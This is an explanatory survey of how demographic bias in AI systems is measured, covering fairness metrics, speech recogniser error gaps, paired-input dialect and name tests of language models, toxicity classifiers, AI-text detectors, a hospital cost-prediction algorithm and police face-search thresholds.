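Comparing dozens of algorithms across many groups is easier with a single number for each, and researchers have proposed several. One divides the highest group error rate by the lowest. Another divides the highest by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together. The two can rank algorithms differently, as in this invented example of false positives per million comparisons:

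| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Algorithm Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 3.3 |

Algorithm Y scores better on the first measure, and X scores better on the second. X works unusually well for one group and about equally well for the other three, whereas Y works worse for one group than for the rest. Most people would probably worry more about Y, but the first measure doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

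The choice of metric can also change which group a single system appears to treat unfairly. If group B has more false positives and group A has more false negatives, the system will look unfair to B when measured by false positives and unfair to A when measured by false negatives.

The choice of threshold also affects the measured disparity. Some academic papers compare groups using a separate threshold for each, the one that gives that group its best accuracy. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such figures for comparison with earlier work, but warns that they make systems look fairer than they are and strongly discourages their use. A system with one threshold for everyone will not perform as these figures suggest. In the example of groups A and B above, a threshold of 65 for B would remove the disparity from the table,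 but every actual user would still face a threshold of 60.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied several common metrics to face recognition models and found their assessments inconsistent. It proposes reporting an index of how much the metrics disagree alongside the metrics themselves. In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners reached a similar conclusion, that no single metric is reliable.

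Under an international standard published in 2024, testers should report the differences and ratios between groups for both kinds of error. The standard does not prescribe a single overall score, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes. Publishing each group's error rates is safest, since readers can calculate whichever summary they need from the rates but can't recover the rates from a summary.

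### Speech recognition in 2020

The best-known benchmark study of speech recognition is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. The researchers cut the interviews into short clips and matched those from white and Black speakers by age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate across the five systems was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, and every system did worse on the Black speakers. Results like this led Microsoft to admit that its own testing had been too narrow.

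Many of the Black speakers used African American Language, a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. To check whether their wording caused the errors, Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on identical short phrases that speakers in both groups happened to say. The gap was as large on those phrases, so they attributed most of it to the part of the system that models sound.

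The white speakers' recordings, however, came from a project in California, and the Black speakers' came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which contains interviews with people in places such as Washington, DC, and Princeville, North Carolina. The two groups therefore also differed in region, interviewer and recording equipment. Comparing identical phrases removes differences in wording, but a phrase recorded with a worse microphone is still harder to transcribe.

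Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) took up this objection in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They ran OpenAI's Whisper, a newer recogniser, on CORAAL and found that recording practices varied by location and significantly affected accuracy. They called this "confounding by provenance", because how people spoke and how well they were recorded both depended on where the interviews took place. They also confirmed that Whisper did worse on AAL. Some of the 2020 gap may therefore have come from the recordings, so its size is uncertain, but the objection doesn't show that the gap was an artefact.

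### Nine speech models in 2026

Meta's Fair-Speech dataset allows a better test because its speakers were all recorded for the same project and read the same set of sentences. It contains about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States, along with each speaker's ethnicity, age, gender and first language. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine openly available models on it in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026). Of the seven ethnic groups, Black speakers had the highest word error rate with every model. Speakers' phones and surroundings may still have differed, but differences between two research projects can't explain this result.

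The table compares an older model, wav2vec2-large, with two newer ones.

| | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.3% | 0.8 | 1.09 |
| qwen3-asr-1.7b | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.03 |

From the first model to the last, the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers shrank by almost ten percentage points, while the ratio of Black to white error rates nearly doubled. A Black speaker who dictates 1,000 words has to correct about 85 errors with the last model instead of 416 with the first, which is a large benefit. But errors fell by 89% for white speakers and by only 80% for Black speakers.

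The difference in points is more useful for estimating how much extra work or harm a group suffers, and the ratio is more useful for seeing whether developers are solving the problem equally well for everyone. A ratio alone can make a bad system look fair. Wav2vec2-large has the lowest ratio between best- and worst-served groups of all nine models because it does badly for everyone, which Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". When they erased 30% of the audio, the ratio fell for every model, but Qwen3-asr-1.7b got about 34% of all words wrong, compared with 5% on the intact recordings.

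Fairness metrics give conflicting results for Whisper-large-v3, so whether it is fairer than qwen3-asr-1.7b depends on which groups one compares. The gap between its error rates for Black and white speakers is small enough to be due to chance. But the ratio of its highest group error rate to its lowest is 3.13, slightly worse than the 3.03 of qwen3-asr-1.7b, because Whisper made far fewer errors on another ethnic group.

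The newest recognisers feed sound into a large language model, which writes the transcript. Because such models learn mainly from standard written English, Ginjala and colleagues tested whether they might "correct" the speech of people who talk differently. The results did not support this concern for ethnicity. Granite-speech-8b, which uses a language model in this way, had a ratio of 2.28 between the worst- and best-served groups, lower than the ratios for all three versions of Whisper tested.

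### Failures that an average hides

The same study also tested accents, using Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in large-v3, although large-v3 was the most accurate of the three overall. About half of large-v3's errors on these speakers were inserted words. Some were long repetitions, and others were plausible inventions, as when it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

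A reader of that transcript would have no reason to suspect a mistake, but the word error rate counts every wrong word equally, whether it produces obvious nonsense or a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Whisper-large-v3 inserted few words when transcribing American and Canadian speakers, so anyone who tested it only on them would have missed the problem.

Tests on clean recordings can also understate disparities. Qwen3-asr-1.7b had the smallest accent ratio in quiet conditions, but with moderate background noise its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. A company that tests a recogniser in a quiet room therefore can't assume it will serve the same groups equally well in a call centre.

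### Separating pronunciation from grammar

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two features of African American Language (AAL), one of pronunciation and one of grammar, instead of comparing Black and white speakers. AAL speakers often simplify a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes'". They may also leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Both features follow regular rules. For example, speakers can drop "is" roughly where standard English allows it to be shortened to "'s", but they don't drop "was".

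The researchers took 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL, marked where speakers could have dropped "is" or "are" or simplified consonants and whether they did, and ran five speech recognisers on the utterances. A missing "is" or "are" raised the word error rate of the whole utterance more than simplified consonants did. Simplified consonants mainly caused errors in the word that contained them, and their effect on the overall rate was small and statistically significant in only one system.

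Mojarad and Tang also tested whether each feature worsens the other's effect. A recogniser uses neighbouring words to guess an unclear one, so misrecognising "tes'" might deprive it of the context it needs to handle a missing "is". They found no sign of this. When the features occurred together, their effects were additive, though the study could not rule out a moderate interaction.

These results are compatible with the 2020 finding that sound accounted for most of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues compared groups of speakers, so their measurement included every difference in pronunciation, rhythm and recording, whereas Mojarad and Tang isolated one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar. The objection about two separate sources does not apply to Mojarad and Tang's study because all its recordings came from a corpus of Black speakers, although differences between CORAAL's locations could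 still affect the results.

Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Mojarad and Tang cite a similar finding by Metzger and colleagues, who tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Mojarad and Tang recommend training recognisers on speech that contains the features the recognisers get wrong. Developers who look only at the average word error rate would have trouble choosing that speech, because an error as specific as transcribing "tes'" as the wrong word barely changes the average.

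## Paired-input tests of language systems

Koenecke and colleagues ruled out wording as the cause of speech recognisers' extra errors by comparing the systems on identical phrases. In a paired-input test, the tester similarly gives a system two versions of one text that differ only in a cue of group membership, such as a name, a dialect or a statement of who the writer is. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference.

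Paired-input tests are based on experiments in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. Applications with minority names get fewer callbacks, as Törnberg notes in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). A language model is easier to test than an employer because the tester can submit both versions of thousands of applications in separate sessions.

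Suppose a company uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. A tester takes 200 applications and submits each one twice, once from "Emily" and once from "Lakisha". The invented results are:

| | Lakisha: interview | Lakisha: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Emily: interview** | 96 | 24 |
| **Emily: reject** | 8 | 72 |

Emily got an interview for 120 of the 200 applications (60%) and Lakisha for 104 (52%). The verdict was the same in 168 pairs. In the other 32, it favoured Emily 24 times and Lakisha 8 times. If these changes were random, they would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 8 would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such tests.

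Comparing averages can also miss changes in individual verdicts. If the 32 had split 16 to 16, both names would have had the same interview rate, but 16% of the applications would still have received two different verdicts. Some models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a careful tester also submits identical copies to see how often the verdict changes when the input is the same.

A paired test can reveal errors without the correct answers that a benchmark test needs. Two applications that differ only in a cue about the applicant's group should get the same verdict, so if the verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, though the test can't show which. This reasoning fails if the cue is relevant to the task. For example, a patient's age can rightly change medical advice.

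### Toxicity classifiers and African American Language

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American Language (AAL), the second sentence means the same as the first, and speakers don't find it rude.

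For their main test, however, the researchers used unpaired tweets from two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which online workers had been paid to label for other studies. A program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in AAL or in English more typical of white users. The researchers trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly called 46.3% of inoffensive AAL tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. The second wrongly called 26.0% of non-abusive AAL tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in white-aligned English.

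The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAL tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). These figures imply that annotators had labeled at least 87% of the AAL test tweets "offensive", so a classifier that called nearly everything in AAL offensive would usually agree with them. Anyone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAL speakers.

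The annotators might have been right about those tweets, because the first collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database and its AAL tweets may have been unusually rude. To test whether the labels depended on what annotators knew, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate the same 1,351 tweets with different information. One group saw only the text, another also saw the likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. When workers were asked whether an AAL tweet could offend anyone, 42.5% of answers were "yes" without the extra information and 33.1% with the dialect. With "maybe" counted as half, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

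So part of the fault lay in the labels, and a classifier trained on them learned it. The experiment doesn't establish the correct label for any tweet. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap's team, which found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

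The problem extended beyond two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five classifiers tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American Language (AAL).

### Language models' judgments of speakers

Linguists have long used "matched guise" experiments, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models, using 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". Neither version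 mentions race.

The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. To compare the two versions, one can divide a word's probability after the AAL tweet by its probability after the translation, take the natural logarithm, and average over all pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAL tweet and 1% after the translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. An average of zero means that the dialect makes no difference on average to the word's probability.

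The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For the three older models, the five adjectives most associated with African American Language included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white American students had also picked for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The answers were much more positive when the researchers asked about African Americans directly. GPT-4 associated African Americans with words like "brilliant" when the prompt named them, but with words like "lazy" when it only quoted their dialect.

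These associations are stereotyping rather than error, but Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. The models matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAL and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants already found guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAL tweets and 22.8% of cases with standard English tweets.

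A tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of a crime, so the convictions in both dialects were unfounded. The conviction rates are therefore a poor guide to how a model would judge a real case, but the difference between the dialects still shows that dialect affected the verdict. The published rates combine the matched pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets in each dialect. The researchers report that both sets gave consistent results.

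Neither of the usual remedies reduced the hidden prejudice. It was stronger in larger models, even though they understood AAL better. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans more favourable than GPT-3's, but its associations with their dialect remained about as negative. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and train against open racism because they know about it, whereas common feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. If so, developers didn't anticipate the dialect gap, though the researchers infer this from published data sets and couldn't inspect how companies trained their models.

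### Names and dialects in newer models

Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on names and dialect. For the names experiment, he inserted names typical of five ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and asked yes-or-no questions about the person, collecting about four million answers. For the dialect experiment, he wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 messages in both AAL and standard English.

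Names and dialect had opposite effects on the models' hiring judgments. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and the advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points. But all 19 called the writers of AAL introductions hireable less often than the writers of the same introductions in standard English, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suspects that companies trained their models against the well-known bias in names and overcorrected. His data fit that explanation but can't confirm it.

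The share of AAL texts that models judged professional in tone was 77 points lower than the share of standard English texts. Some of that gap may be convention, since many readers expect professional writing to be in standard English. The toxicity result is harder to excuse. Eighteen models rated the AAL messages toxic more often, by 9 points on average, although the content was identical. Törnberg's messages therefore avoid the possible objection to Sap and colleagues' tweets that the two groups were writing about different things.

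The other effects of names were small. The share of people whom models called self-disciplined was 6 points lower with Black names, and the share they called aggressive was 1.2 points higher. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 showed a statistically significant gap. Törnberg emphasizes that 18 of 19 models often lean the same way. But the models were given the same biographies and were probably trained on much of the same web text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be.

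Employers usually compare applicants instead of rating each one alone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparison affects dialect bias, using the same 2,019 tweet pairs as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models saw either one tweet at a time or both versions together.

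The researchers measured the gap by dividing the average difference in scores by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models were given one tweet at a time, the gap for articulateness was 0.59 to 0.69 in favour of standard English, a moderate effect, and the gap for determination was negligible. When they were given both versions of a tweet together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by 52% on average. A company that checks its model by scoring applications one at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a system that ranks them.

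Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap in scores by training Llama to give the AAL version of each tweet the score it had given the standard version. When Llama scored one tweet at a time, this training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are much newer than the models in the 2024 study, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several more that these experiments don't cover. The change between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is a reason not to assume that a newer model has lost the prejudice just because it no longer expresses it.

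### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

Much of the evidence on unequal error comes from groups whose texts differ in more than one cue. A well-known example concerns AI-text detectors, which schools and journals use to identify writing by chatbots. Many rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Chatbots mostly produce likely words, so their writing has low perplexity, as does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary.

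*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

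The two sets of writers also differed in age, task and topic, and the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese website. To test whether vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the essays, which paired each essay with a reworded version of itself. When ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the share flagged fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The second result is ambiguous because ChatGPT had written part of those essays, so a flag was no longer clearly an error. The first result doesn't have this problem, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after ChatGPT had reworded them.

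*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using human editors. It compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with the versions native speakers had edited for a commercial service, and ran 13 openly available detectors on both. The table shows the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used, that each of five detectors wrongly flagged.

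| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Editing by a native speaker made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag it. The choice of detector mattered far more than the editing. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, while Log-rank at its standard setting flagged all of them. Park and colleagues had only manuscripts by non-native speakers, so they could not measure the disparity that Liang's team reported, but their results show that it need not hold for every detector. One of the three researchers works for the editing company.

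Liang and colleagues remarked that, paradoxically, non-native writers might need AI to avoid being accused of using it. Later tests suggest that using AI this way would now raise the risk of an accusation. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses another team's test in which detectors classed 97% to 100% of people's original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished the wording. The risk also depends on the chatbot. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, the detector GPTZero gave research abstracts an average AI probability of 55.5% if Gemini had polished them and 19.8% if ChatGPT had.

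Du and Koga criticise the test of letters for treating authors at American institutions as native speakers, since many of them grew up elsewhere. A paired test does not need to sort people this way, because it compares each text with another version of itself.

### Whose quotations models credit

A tester can't hold the content fixed when the content identifies the person. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models credit quotations to the right authors. A tester can't keep a sentence by Alice Walker and change its correct author to a white man. The researchers instead matched authors on fame, measured by the number of Google results for their names, because models recognise famous authors more often. One of their two sets has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

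The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked directly for the author, even these two were right only about a quarter of the time on this set. Their accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for white men than for any other group.

The researchers then asked for the context of a quotation without naming its author. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of quotations by white men, 60% of those by white women or Black men, and 64% of those by Black women. In one case it did not name Walker, although it had identified her when asked directly. When the prompt included the correct author's name, GPT-5.1 failed to give it for only about 4% of quotations in each of the four groups. Some other models still showed a disparity. Llama-4 Maverick omitted or replaced the name for 15% of white men's quotations and 26% of Black women's.

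These are clearly errors when the question is who wrote something, because that question has a right answer. Leaving out a name that nobody asked for is not necessarily a mistake, as Berman and colleagues acknowledge. The cause is also less certain than in a paired test. Two equally famous people may differ in period, in subject, or in how often websites repeat their sentences, and Google results for a name measure none of these. A better-controlled test could attach different names to the same little-known sentence in the prompt and count how often the model repeats each name.

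### Names, prompts and hidden cues

A name can suggest class or age as well as ethnicity, so a gap between "Lakisha" and "Emily" might reflect either of those instead. Törnberg's method makes this more likely, because for each group he picked the 40 names that a language model associated most distinctively with that group. Using many names averages out the oddities of any one, but not an association with class that most of them share. A tester could separate these effects from that of ethnicity by stating each applicant's age and background in the text, or by comparing names that differ in class within one ethnic group.

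Whether a model is responding to race or to class affects how to correct it, because training it to ignore race might leave a bias about class in place. The distinction may not matter to Lakisha, who loses the interview either way.

Tests of dialect have the same difficulty, because a model might respond negatively to any nonstandard English, or to anything that resembles a spelling mistake. Hofmann and colleagues checked this by testing other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They found that neither explanation could account for the stereotypes evoked by African American Language (AAL), and that individual AAL features, such as the "be" in "I be so happy", were enough to evoke them.

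Critics can also object that the prompts are artificial, since no court asks a chatbot to convict someone based on a tweet. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, wrote their AAL prompts with help from a language model, and the published version contains "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which isn't grammatical in any dialect. The real tweets are also unusual, because the researchers who collected the 2,019 pairs kept only tweets that a program identified as AAL with 99.9% confidence. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more features of AAL, so the effect is probably smaller for someone who uses only a few of them.

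Artificial prompts can still show whether the cue can change the output at all, but not how often it does so in practice. An exaggerated dialect may inflate the measured gap, while rating one text at a time may shrink it, as Kondapally and colleagues found. The unmatched tweets in Hofmann's study partly address this problem, since they are closer to what an employer would find on applicants' social media, where no two people write the same thing.

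A model that shows no bias when the prompt states a person's identity may still show bias when the identity is only implied. An auditor who tested Törnberg's models only for hiring bias by name would have concluded that they favoured minorities. Haq and Saldías found that the two kinds of cue differed in the opposite direction when they asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The answers were less like the original text when the user claimed to be Black, but slightly more like it when the instruction was in African American Language. The models were also more cautious with users who stated their identity.

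Stated identities can also cause wrong answers. Haq and Saldías describe an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little education, poor English or a home outside the United States.

Open cues can do more damage than hidden ones, although Hofmann's results might suggest otherwise. When Kondapally and colleagues showed both tweets together and labelled their dialects, the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model grew. When they showed one tweet at a time, the same labels made DeepSeek-V3 less biased.

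## Records of systems in use

Operational records can sometimes show how often a system fails in ordinary use, which paired-input tests can't do because they use constructed cases. An organisation that runs a system collects real inputs, such as blurred CCTV stills instead of studio portraits. It also has records of the scores the system gave, the threshold at which staff acted on them, and sometimes what happened afterwards to the people it scored.

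Records of systems in use often don't show whether a decision was correct. Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants and approves 700. After a few years it can count how many of the 700 defaulted, but it will never know how many of the 300 it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate how often it wrongly refuses people. If it doesn't record ethnicity, it can't even compare default rates between ethnic groups.

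Hospital records are a useful exception because doctors keep treating patients whether or not a model selects them, and many American hospitals ask patients to state their race.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

Some American hospitals give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These care programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

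Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Working with a large academic hospital, they compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' later medical records and insurance claims. They also knew what data the software used and what it predicted, which outside researchers can rarely find out.

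The software took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. It used these to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year, which determined the patient's risk score. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% of patients for the care programme and asked family doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. If the scores measured need, patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. These measurements are important because a count of illnesses, unlike a blood test result, depends partly on which ones doctors have diagnosed.

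### Why accurate predictions led to wrong decisions

The software was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted only their costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost no disparity.

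The error came from using cost as a proxy label for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices, but could not measure how much each contributed.

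An invented example shows how this leads to a wrong decision. Suppose each chronic illness results in $2,500 of care a year for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient, and the care programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Even if the model predicts every cost exactly, the programme will admit a white patient with four illnesses and turn away a Black patient who is just as ill, because a Black patient needs five to qualify.

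Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, call this "performance-invariant bias" because the model's measured performance is the same for both groups. They contrast it with cases where a model performs worse on one group, such as software that misses more disease in Black patients' chest X-rays. More data from the badly served group can improve the X-ray software, but a model trained on more records of Black patients' costs would only learn the same spending gap.

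Gulamali and colleagues also developed a way to look for such a bias in a small sample. They took 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, and estimated how much data a simple model would need to learn the patterns in each group under each of three possible labels. If the model needs much more data for the high-risk patients in one group than in the other, the label may identify different kinds of patient in each group. Among high-risk patients, the gap between the races differed significantly depending on the label. The method can compare only labels already recorded, so it would not help if all of them were distorted.

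### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. The table shows how much of the hospital's total costs and illness each model's top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
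| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on illness was somewhat better at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs. A developer who looked only at overall performance could have justified choosing any of the three labels.

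In a simulation, the study's researchers also replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict, and a real model would not have that data in advance. The increase from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to the effect a new label can have.

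Doctors made most of the final enrollment decisions, so they could have corrected the ranking, but they undid little of the disparity even though they had information from their patients' medical records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients from each band of scores at random, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it had picked the patients predicted to have the most illnesses from each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

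When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined illness with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

No version of the label measured which patients would benefit most from the care programme. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will, but some of those patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help much. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

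The manufacturer's response suggests that it had not anticipated the error. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used products judged them by how well they did it. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients with the same needs. A developer who knew that research could have foreseen the problem. Hospitals also had no standard check that would have revealed it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models in use are biased.

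### Face searches in the Police National Database

Police records of face searches rarely show who was actually in the picture. When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns the most similar faces whose scores reach a threshold. If none of them is the suspect, the police may never learn who the suspect was.

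Counts of searches are therefore weak evidence of errors. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, some of them in a separate database for child abuse investigations, led to 81 positive matches, about 2%. The other 98% were not necessarily failures, since many of the people pictured may never have been in the databases. Such totals also can't show whether the software works worse for one group.

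The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned from the laboratory in the winter of 2023. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the database included the person in the picture. In another 3,914 it did not, so any face the software returned was a false positive.

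The table shows the results at five thresholds. The second column gives the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database. The remaining columns give the share that returned at least one wrong person when the person searched for was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
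|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The choice of threshold determines how large the disparity is. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 found the right person in another 1.6% of searches, but raised the false positive rate for Black women from 1.2% to 9.9%. At 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of the Black people in the database, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people.

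As with speech recognition, a ratio alone can be misleading. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects, but this ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white subjects was so low. At 0.70, the ratio was only about 4, but half of the searches for Black subjects returned a wrong person.

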